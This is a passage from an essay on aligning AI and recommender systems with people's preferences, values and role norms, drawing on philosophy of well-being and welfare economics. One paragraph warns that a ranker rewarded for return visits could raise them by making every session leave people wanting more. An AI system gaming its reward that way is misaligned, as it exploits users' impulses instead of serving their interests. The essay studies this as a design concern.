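Here s is the time since that session, a₁ depends on how well the session's items matched the person's impulses, and a₂ depends on how well they matched what the person values. The β's set how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is assumed to be larger. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to 2% of its initial strength and the reflective effect to 37%. A burst of visits that quickly fades therefore points to moreish content, and a lasting increase points to content the person valued.

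Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a recommender can recover both sets of tastes from enough data on visits. It can then rank items by the reflective set alone. They tested this on a simulated person with a thousand items. Ranking by the estimated reflective tastes achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by the sum of the two sets, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half as much once the two sets conflicted even slightly. When most of the items were good for the person, the two methods did about equally well.

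The simulated person behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results show that the mathematics works but provide little evidence about real people. To study the effect of the fading rates, the researchers used 1,024 samples of a thousand sessions each, all from the one simulated person. Someone who opened an app twenty times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many sessions. A platform would have to pool data from people who seem alike, as the paper suggests, and would then learn more about a type of person than about any individual.

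Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too. The statistics can separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but they can't show that the slow one measures what the person values. That is the proposal's normative assumption. It would fail for someone who has opened the same app every night for a year out of habit or loneliness, or for a user who underestimates how hard the feed is to leave. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. When they gave the two effects the same fading rate, their method could no longer tell impulses from values. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, since a person who finds a flat through an app has little reason to open it the following week, however useful the session was.

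Agarwal and colleagues expect the method, averaged over many people, to be a better guide to what people value than engagement is, and they cite studies in which people who got more from a service tended to stay with it. That seems reasonable, but return visits are still behaviour. A platform that rewarded its ranker for them might find that the easiest way to increase them is to make every session leave people wanting more. Agarwal and colleagues give the same warning about maximising the number of daily users.

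### Whether there is a consistent self to recover

Every proposal so far assumes that a self with settled preferences lies behind the impulses. Behavioural economists often make a similar assumption. When someone chooses inconsistently, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

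Their first example is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The difference is hard to defend as rational, but it doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little, and there may be no correct price.

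They then imagine a customer called Joe in a cafeteria, who takes cream cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. The usual way to decide which he really prefers is to ask what he would choose with complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine a version of Joe with all three, called SuperReasoner, at the same counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle how much health is worth how much pleasure. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Correcting Joe's mistakes would then leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

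Appealing to System 2 doesn't restore the inner agent either. Psychologists who accept the two systems generally think the deliberate System 2 developed later than the automatic System 1. Kahneman describes System 2 as something System 1 calls on when it runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect a support service of this kind to have complete and consistent preferences of its own. This counts particularly against Agarwal and colleagues' method, which assumes that each person has a fixed list of reflective tastes and tries to estimate it.

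Hausman, who had defended this kind of correction, agreed that there is no inner rational agent but denied that the correction requires one. His example is a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but occasionally binges and regrets it immediately. We can say that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational, and we can base this only on her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret, which are all part of her ordinary psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, replied that this verdict makes sense only if we assume an inner rational agent.

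A defender could also define someone's corrected preferences as the ones they would have if their aims, beliefs and choices fitted together, whatever process produced them. This definition doesn't require an inner agent. But people can usually remove an inconsistency in more than one way. The woman with the video app could give up the late videos, or she could give up the aim of sleeping early and stop feeling bad about the videos. Either would make her consistent, so consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

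The best reply to Infante and colleagues therefore gives up the claim that everyone has an underlying ranking that is complete and consistent, and relies on cases where people have already sided with one of their conflicting desires. If the woman regrets the late viewing and pays for an app that locks her out, she is treating it as a lapse, and a designer can agree with her without assuming there is a rational agent inside her head. Infante and colleagues come close to granting this. They allow that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They also accept that people make plain mistakes when an objective standard exists, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity.

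Kleinberg and colleagues' model requires little more than a rough idea of how long a person wants to stay and whether the time was worth it, and people can often say both. But a ranker decides far more than when to stop. It also decides which of two videos goes at the top of the screen, as the cafeteria decides whether cake or fruit goes at the front of the counter, and people watch what is at the top. Most viewers have no view about which video they should have seen first, and regret neither. For those decisions, Infante and colleagues would let a designer remove the inconsistencies from viewers' choices to build a workable model, provided that nobody presents the result as what the viewers really wanted.

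## The case that getting what you prefer may not be good for you

An app that interpreted the woman's behaviour perfectly could give her exactly what she prefers on reflection, including which video to see first and when to stop. Whether this would make her better off depends on what well-being is, which philosophers have long disputed.

### What the theory claims

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided answers to that question into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Philosophers often write "desire" where economists write "preference", but for most of this debate the difference doesn't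 matter.

Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred happens, even if the person feels nothing. In the simplest version of the preference satisfaction theory, which Heathwood (2005) sets out in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, a person's well-being is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones. Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, so someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the music but not from satisfying the desire to turn on the player.

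The theory's main attraction is that it ties a person's good to what they care about. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to think that it could fail to engage them at all. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, considers this the most important reason for the theory. The theory also covers harms that people never feel. If a man strongly wants his friends to be honest with him and they lie to him all his life, he is worse off under the theory even if he never finds out.

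Another attraction of preference theories is that they don't require anyone to judge what is worth wanting. Parfit calls them purely descriptive, because they rely only on what people want and would want if they knew the facts. Economists have a further reason to favor these theories, since choices seem to reveal preferences and so make well-being measurable. Heathwood replies that making well-being easier to measure doesn't make a theory more likely to be true.

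### Preferences that rest on a mistake

A thirsty man wants to drink from a river and doesn't know that it is polluted. He gets what he wants and falls ill. A chatbot user is in the same position when they give a thumbs-up to tax advice that will get them fined.

The usual remedy is to count only informed preferences. Harsanyi did this with Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine, and so did James Griffin, who thought this objection to counting people's actual preferences overwhelming. Fumagalli distinguishes two versions. An informed preference theory counts preferences that people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, and allows for some gaps and inconsistencies. An ideal preference theory counts only the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

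Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need fixing. Suppose quenching the man's thirst is worth 5 to him, and being ill frustrates desires worth 40. If he drinks, his total is 5 − 40 = −35. If he stays thirsty, it is −5. On this theory, then, drinking was bad for him overall, though the drink did him some good apart from its effects. That seems right, because if he were going to die of something else before the illness began, he would have been better off drinking. The same reasoning applies to someone who skips the dentist out of fear and then gets a toothache.

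Heathwood also considers a sleepless viewer whom a late-night infomercial persuades to want a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. Such desires often vanish when the parcel arrives, and Heathwood doesn't count those as satisfied, because the person must still want the thing while getting it. If the viewer overspent, the frustrations that follow can count against the purchase under the theory. But if the viewer can afford the machine and keeps liking it after it arrives, Heathwood concludes that the viewer is better off, regardless of how the advertiser produced the desire.

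This is a good defence of the theory, but it gives little help to a company that wants to cite clicks as proof of benefit. Whether the drink was good for the person depends on a sum over the rest of their life, which a log of one evening doesn't cover.

Some preferences would persist however much the person knew. John Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead, and still prefers the grass. Someone who fully understood the alternatives might even most prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as possible. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences from what society should promote, but that doesn't settle whether satisfying them benefits the person who has them.

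Heathwood says that the grass counter and the sadist do benefit from getting what they want. He argues that a life can rank high in well-being and low in virtue, dignity or achievement, and that we care about all of these. We pity the grass counter for what he fails to achieve, but we would probably harm him by dragging him off the lawn. Part of what outrages us about the sadist is that he is doing well. I find this persuasive about the sadist, but less so about the grass counter, whose friends would surely say they wanted something better *for him*.

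### Preferences about other people

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger later recovered. On the simplest theory, which holds that satisfying any of your desires is good for you, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible. Someone who gives to an online fundraiser for a child's operation and never learns the result is in much the same position. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses an odder example from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Even if it is, that does nothing for the person who wants it.

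Parfit replies that only preferences about one's own life count, a view he calls the Success Theory. He gives the example of a parent in exile who can never get news of home. On this view, if an avalanche kills one of the children, the parent's own life has not gone worse, because the wish for the children to flourish was about the children's lives. But if the children's lives go badly because of how the parent raised them, the parent has failed at something central to the parent's own life and is worse off without knowing it.

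The restriction may exclude too much. Heathwood points out that a devoted fan benefits when the team wins, although the fan's wish was about the team. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that the restriction also excludes too little, since similar counterexamples arise for preferences about one's own life. Heathwood's 2005 paper defended the simple theory against seven kinds of supposedly defective desire, but conceded that the theory was probably false because of cases like that of the stranger.

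Self-sacrifice raises a related problem for the theory that getting what you prefer is good for you. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full, and your friend eats it. You crave it all evening, but you would make the same choice again. Because you got the outcome you preferred, the theory seems to imply that you served your own interests and sacrificed nothing.

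Sen described this gap between choice and welfare with his idea of commitment, and Heathwood (2019) tries to close it from within the theory by distinguishing two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, meaning what they look forward to or feel some enthusiasm for. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction bears on well-being. In the behavioural sense, you wanted your friend to have the slice of pizza, but you were attracted to having it yourself, so you did give something up.

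The distinction also explains why doing what one most prefers can feel so bad. A smoker spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment he does what he most prefers, which is not to smoke, yet he would call it a terrible month. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, it would have been better for him to have smoked, because not smoking never attracted him and he chose it for a later benefit that he didn't live to receive.

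If Heathwood is right, clicks record the wrong kind of wanting. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. It is hard to see how turning one on does him any good. People who open an app whenever they pick up their phone may resemble him, but their usage log would look much like that of someone who had looked forward to using the app all day.

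A preference for one's own harm produces a paradox. Suppose a person has two unsatisfied desires, each of strength 3, which put their well-being at −6. The person also wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off. If that desire is satisfied, the total rises to 4 and the person is no longer badly off, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total falls to −16 and the person is badly off, so the desire is satisfied. Heathwood replies that the problem comes from desire itself, because someone whose only desire was that none of their desires be satisfied would raise the same paradox without any theory of well-being.

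### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit's best-known objection concerns a desire that someone creates in order to satisfy it. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

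If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your standing wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 3, you gain 10 and lose 3 each day, so after a year the addiction has added 2,555 to your total. On the simple theory, Parfit has done you a great favour. He finds this implausible, and you need not be a hedonist to agree. A notification badge does the same on a smaller scale, creating an urge to clear it that a single tap satisfies. A company that measured benefit by counting satisfied urges would conclude that it should send more notifications.

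Parfit shows that we can't fix the preference theory by ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has an intense desire for it to stop, and would certainly prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to say that the pain wasn't bad for them.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Suppose an addiction gives you cravings every morning. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even once you were addicted. You took the cravings into account when you formed that preference, so they don't count again. Parfit supports this view with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up the satisfactions, the endless life must eventually have the higher total, however small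 the daily amount. Most people would prefer the fifty years, and Parfit thinks they would be right.

Heathwood objects that global preferences bring back the problem of sacrifice. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill only you. If you divert it, you choose the life you prefer as a whole, so a global theory seems to imply that dying was best for you. Adding up future satisfactions avoids this result, because you would have none after you died, but it again implies that the drug benefits you.

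Genuine attraction is supposed to handle both cases. If the addict takes the drug without enthusiasm, as Quinn's man turns on radios, the injections are no benefit. If the drug does attract the addict, Heathwood accepts that it is a benefit and compares it to a new food or hobby that someone comes to love. Parfit's drug, after all, causes no illness, takes no time from work or family and never requires a larger dose.

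That comparison is less convincing if the addict still wants to be rid of the drug, since few people feel that way about a hobby they love. The case also leaves out most of what makes a feed hard to judge. Feeds give people some pleasure, unlike the drug, and take up hours they could have spent on something else. The example shows that creating and satisfying a craving isn't automatically a benefit, but not that people who regularly return to an app get nothing from it.

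### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People can also come to want less because they have little. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted this process, which people don't notice in themselves, with the Stoics' advice to try deliberately to want only what one can have. Amartya Sen gave the problem a political form, with examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who may each judge that their lives are going well (recalled in Hersch, *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*). Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged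 them to discuss it.

On the simplest theory, a government could make such people better off just as effectively by lowering their hopes as by supplying the water. A similar case involving a chatbot would be a lonely man who no longer hopes for friends, asks only for an hour's conversation with the chatbot each night, and rates every conversation highly.

Information solves part of the problem. Nussbaum's villagers wanted more once they saw their situation differently, so their earlier contentment was a poor guide to their informed preferences. But someone might know all about a better life and still have no taste for it. Parfit therefore considers the preferences a person would have in each of the lives open to them, as well as those they have now. In his example, he could spend an evening at a party or at home with *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice, so a lack of regret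 can't show which evening is better. He instead compares how strongly he would prefer each one. If he would be very glad of the play and only mildly glad of the party, the play gives him the better evening. By this test the lonely man's ratings aren't enough to show what is good for him, because he might value friends far more if he had them.

Heathwood's account is harder to defend here. He compares a man who enjoys background music in a waiting room with his twin, who is listening to Mozart. If they want their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally, Heathwood says they are equally well off. The man with dull tastes does worse only if he tires of them sooner or never wants anything as intensely. This is plausible for music, but if we extend it to Sen's examples, a housewife who intensely wants the little she is allowed could be as well off as anyone, which most readers of Sen will not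 accept.

Parfit's test requires someone to compare lives in which a person would have different tastes. The main difficulty for the most ambitious versions of the theory has been deciding who could make that comparison.

### The ideal adviser

In Railton's version, an idealised, fully informed self acts as an adviser, and the question is what it would want for your actual self. This can differ from what it would want for itself, because a person who knew everything would have no use for a map or a dictionary, while you may need both.

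A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay, describes how an AI might work out what a man would choose if he were better informed. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts his choices. The model predicts that he will drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The AI then separates his values from his beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he will choose water. The commenter admits that separating values from beliefs would be very difficult in a realistic model of a human.

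Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no such approach can work. One difficulty he raised is that a person may be able to judge some lives only by living them. An adviser who lived one life and then another would judge the second with the first in mind, so the order might affect the verdict. If the adviser forgot the first life before starting the second, it is unclear how they could compare the two. An adviser who had experienced near perfection might also conclude that the ordinary self they advise would be better off dead.

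The same commenter replies that an adviser could work from an accurate description of each life without having experienced its appeal. Someone addicted to heroin may think heroin is wonderful, and we wouldn't want an adviser to treat this as a reason to supply the drug. The adviser should judge possible lives by the person's present values. That avoids the problem of order but brings back the problem of adaptation, because if a person has learned to expect little, their present values may be the ones in doubt.

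Connie Rosati's objections, summarised in a review by Norlin (1995), concern the relationship between the adviser and the person. An adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts people's feelings when someone freely points out their faults. If the person has no empathy, the adviser will care about things the person doesn't, which undermines the theory's main attraction, that your good should engage *you*. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined insensitivity changes who you are, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

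Norlin answered that Rosati had found the adviser perplexing but had not proved such an adviser impossible. He also pointed out that the objections depend on the adviser knowing everything. They have much less force against a theory based on what the person would want if they knew as much as they were capable of knowing.

### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli takes this more modest route, calling the ideal version untenable and defending the informed one against five objections. Two of them came up earlier, in connection with behaviour. Infante and colleagues see no rational agent inside the faulty human being. Fumagalli answers that the theory sets standards for preferences without specifying how they are produced.

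The second objection is that nobody can work out people's informed preferences. Fumagalli replies that economists can start from the choices that are consistent with one another and add other evidence, such as eye-tracking data on whether people looked at all the options. When people's choices change with how the options are presented, economists can often give a range. For the coffee mugs, they might conclude only that a typical student valued a mug at between $3.12 and $7.12. A range can't settle the choice between two videos whose values both fall within it, but it can rule out a third whose value falls well below.

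Critics also object that economists use "preference" in conflicting senses, or that they should replace preferences with more basic desires. Fumagalli thinks that different senses suit different purposes, and that desires raise the same questions as preferences, such as whether to count actual or informed ones and how they relate to well-being.

Hausman and Michael McPherson raise the remaining and most important objection, that preferring something doesn't make it better for you, however many conditions we put on the preference. Fumagalli replies that informed preferences can make up a person's well-being through other goods, including the satisfaction people feel when they get what they want. He adds that most cases aren't contested, that every theory has some hard cases, and that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences.

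These points show that informed preferences are useful, but not that well-being consists in satisfying them. A hedonist can agree that informed people tend to do better, because they tend to end up happier. The claim that they do better seems to depend on a measure of well-being other than preference satisfaction, since otherwise it would mean only that people who satisfy their informed preferences satisfy more of their informed preferences.

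### Hedonism and objective lists

The rival theories also have serious problems. Hedonism handles the cases of the stranger and the drug, because neither affects how the person feels. But it runs into Harsanyi's objection about illusions, since it counts someone whose friends only pretend to care as no worse off than an equally happy person with loving friends. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) makes the practical objection that happiness is so ambiguous that economists do better to keep preference satisfaction as their measure, even though he doesn't think well-being consists in it.

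On an objective list theory, malnutrition can be bad for people who have stopped minding it, and Parfit's sample list of bad things includes manipulation and deception. The difficulty for the theory is Railton's worry about alienation. If knowledge and beauty are on the list, a scholar in a museum may be doing very well while bored and miserable.

Parfit ends by suggesting that each side may have seen half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love or beauty while strongly wanting them, and neither part is worth much without the other. On this view, a feed could fail people by giving them exactly what they craved or by giving them educational lectures that nobody wanted.

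### Preferences as evidence of well-being

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, avoid choosing between these theories. They were defending cost-benefit analysis, in which economists measure a policy's benefits by how much people would pay for them. They agree that well-being isn't preference satisfaction, but argue that preferences can still indicate it, as a thermometer can indicate a fever without being one. Hersch lists three conditions under which a person's choices are good evidence:

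1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. The person is a competent judge of what will be good for them.
3. The person is choosing for their own benefit.

Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition, and someone so distressed that they mistakenly believe death would be good for them fails the second. Hersch's example for the third is a person who knowingly drinks the arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that arsenic is in the water supply of millions.

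To tell whether the last two conditions hold, an observer needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, for example that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness reduces it. Nobody needs a philosophical theory to accept these. But Hersch observes that they help least where an economist most wants evidence. No platitude covers whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, so the economist has to assume that people judge this about as well as they judge more obvious matters.

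Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best we have. Hersch suspects that the platitudes used to support preferences as a measure support other measures equally well. People are often competent judges of how their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are evidence too. These surveys also fail at times, as when people reported being much happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine.

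The evidential account gives no way to choose between measures when they disagree. Hersch uses the example of Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman's study of colonoscopy patients. The patients' later judgements had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. People may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently. An economist who goes by preferences would choose the longer procedure, while one who adds up the pain from moment to moment would choose the shorter. If the woman enjoyed each video but regretted the evening, her experience in the moment and her later judgement also disagree, and Hausman's platitudes about enjoyment and health support both sides.

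Hersch concludes that policy-makers must then commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or give up trying to promote well-being. That seems too pessimistic in general, because Hersch allows that the measures mostly agree. A feed is probably good for people on any of the theories if they choose it freely, enjoy it at the time, and are glad of it the next morning. But Fumagalli notes that Hausman himself concedes that the conditions are often not all met, so anyone who relies on preferences has to check them case by case.

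### What a click or a thumbs-up is evidence of

Clicks often fail the condition about beliefs, because a viewer chooses a video from its title and thumbnail before she knows what is in it. She also doesn't know what else she could have watched, since the ranker has shown her only a few dozen items out of thousands. She is good at predicting whether a comedian she follows will make her laugh, but much worse at predicting how badly watching a fortieth clip will affect her the next day. She may also click for reasons that have little to do with her own benefit, such as checking on a rival or helping a friend's channel.

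Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually read it, but how well they can judge it depends on what they asked for. A man who wanted a toast for his sister's wedding can tell whether he likes it. If he asked why his chest hurts, he can tell whether the answer was clear and kind, but he may not learn whether it was right until he sees a doctor. A programmer's thumbs-up is better evidence that an answer is good if the programmer has run the code first.

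The paid raters who compare answers during training fail the third condition, because they will not use the answers and are not choosing for their own benefit. Their comparisons might still be evidence of what is good for the eventual user, if they are trying to serve that user and know what would help. Hausman and McPherson's argument is about people choosing for themselves, so a developer who relies on raters needs separate grounds for believing that the raters have both the intention and the knowledge.

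## The case for aligning AI with values and roles instead of preferences

When developers pay someone to compare two chatbot answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the rater's reply isn't a preference in the ordinary sense. The rater judges how good each answer is of its kind, by a standard that has little to do with what the rater likes. For example, a rater who hates poetry can still judge which of two sonnets follows the user's instructions better. On this view, developers already train chatbots on such standards and wrongly describe the result as satisfying preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to openly adopt the standards as their target.

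### The four preferentist theses

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" calls the approach it opposes "preferentist" and divides it into four theses. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values, assumes at least two of them.

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes follow patterns, many of which come from having too little time or attention to find the best option. They would give more weight to decisions that people make after long thought. They also deny that preferences capture everything people value.

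2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, so AI systems should do the same. They reply that an agent can be rational without ranking every pair of options. Utility theory also covers only how to pursue preferences, and gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having.

3. A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They object that preferences vary with time, context and company, so there is often no single set to satisfy. A model of what someone wants from help with homework may be a poor guide to what they want from advice about a career.

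4. A system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They object that any way of combining them needs a moral justification, and that a system built to do this for everyone would put immense power in a few hands.

They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against price. They object to using them for a general assistant that helps someone with all kinds of decisions for years. Russell's machine would be uncertain about a person's preferences but would still try to satisfy them.

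### Why a ranking leaves out the reasons

Suppose a man always orders the lentil curry instead of the beef. He may dislike beef, object to killing cattle, follow a religious rule or be saving money. Each reason produces the same ranking, which is enough to predict his next order from the same menu. Then the restaurant adds beef grown from cells in a tank, at the same price as the lentils. If he objects to slaughter, he may be delighted. If he dislikes beef, he won't care, and if he follows a religious rule, he may need to ask someone whether it's allowed. An assistant ordering for him would have to know why he chose the lentils.

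Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as taste, cost and kindness to animals, weighs those standards against one another to rank the options, and then chooses. The ranking keeps only the result of the weighing. Philosophers call "preference" a thin concept because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, also describe what is good about a thing. *Accounting for Context* (2026) similarly criticizes research on moral uncertainty for often reducing whole ethical theories to orderings of options.

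The later paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that rankings hide differences people care about. Ranking a career above relationships looks the same whether the person does it out of ambition or under social pressure. Rankings also make moral disagreements look like differences of taste. One group may want a platform to permit more speech because open argument helps people find the truth, while another wants stricter rules to protect people's dignity. The two groups could debate these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds, but their rankings leave the reasons out.

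### Choices that one number cannot represent

Sometimes a person can't rank two options. A graduate is choosing between career A, which would keep her near her family, and career B, which offers more interesting work. After months of thought, she finds neither better. Suppose career A now comes with an extra week's holiday. She prefers the improved A to the original, but she still doesn't prefer it to B. If A and B had been exactly equal, the extra week should have decided the matter.

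No reward function can represent her view. If A and B had different scores, the function would rank one above the other, which she doesn't, so they must have the same score, say 10. The improved A must score higher than A, say 10.5. But then it also scores higher than B, and she doesn't rank it above B. Any other numbers would lead to the same conflict.

Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and call her preferences incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Knowing exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer would not have settled the question. A minority of philosophers think that one option in such cases is better but people can't tell which.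 *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for engineers to find.

The usual way of collecting preferences hides this incomparability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that raters generally have to pick one of two options and can't answer that they are incomparable. Suppose 62% of people, forced to choose, pick the improved A over B. Training with a small β can turn that majority into a near-certainty, so the model would give very firm advice to people who had no preference.

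Some decision theorists argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because other people could exploit anyone who has them. The graduate might swap the improved A for B, since she prefers neither, and then swap B for the original A for the same reason. She would end up with a career she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the improved A, she would refuse the original. She can follow this rule without a complete ranking, as long as she remembers her past choices.

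Wang sketches how an AI system might recognise such cases by using several reward models with slightly different weights and preferring one option to another only if all the models agreed. In this invented example, each career is scored out of ten for family and for interest, and the graduate thinks any weight on family between 40% and 60% is reasonable.

| Option | Family | Interest | Score with 60% on family | Score with 40% on family |
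|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Career B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A, slightly improved | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| A, greatly improved | 9.5 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The slightly improved A beats the original under both weightings but beats B under only one, so the system has no preference between it and B. The greatly improved A beats B under both. Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and that decision can change the result. If the range ran only from 48% to 52%, the extra holiday would be enough to put A ahead of B. Wang proposes the design but has not tested it.

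### Norms that fit a role

If a person's preferences are incomplete and keep changing, an assistant needs another guide for its actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow the norms of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. They suggest a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending that one is best, so it would leave the graduate's decision to her. It gives a person's values priority over passing requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to help its user harm others.

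The same approach would apply to a tutor whose student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system aiming to satisfy the student's immediate preference would provide the answers, whereas a good tutor would explain the ideas and leave the exam to the student. Edelman and colleagues use a similar request to show why a written instruction to "be helpful" isn't enough, since a chatbot could take it as a reason to give the answers, to refuse or to explain the concepts.

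Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers can build such assistants by training them on people's judgements of what good assistance looks like. They see Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, as a step in this direction. Much of the proposal therefore concerns who the raters are and what developers ask them. The assistant would still learn its user's preferences, but like a good hotel concierge, it would use them as information it needs to do the job well.

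Wang objects that norms can produce hard choices too. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to help write a reference that leaves out why an employee was dismissed. A good assistant helps its user but also respects other people, including the next employer. It can't settle the conflict by asking the manager, who is one of the parties. *The Specification Trap* raises the same difficulty for constitutional AI, where a list of principles doesn't determine which one takes priority in a given case.

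This is a gap in the proposal, but human professions have it too. Doctors and lawyers have conflicting duties, which they manage with codes of conduct and rulings on past cases. These don't resolve every conflict, but people can read them and argue for changes, which is much harder to do with a reward model's weights.

### Combining the preferences of many people

The reference affects the manager, the employee and the next employer. The traditional way to take account of them all is to add up their preferences, and Harsanyi gave this a mathematical basis in 1955. Suppose that every person obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that all of them share the same beliefs, and that the AI system obeys the axioms too. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

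U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions. One of the axioms requires complete preferences, which the graduate doesn't have. Adding up different people's utilities also requires a common scale. A person's utilities represent only that person's own ranking, so doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the person's influence on the total. Choosing the scale requires a moral judgement that the theorem doesn't supply.

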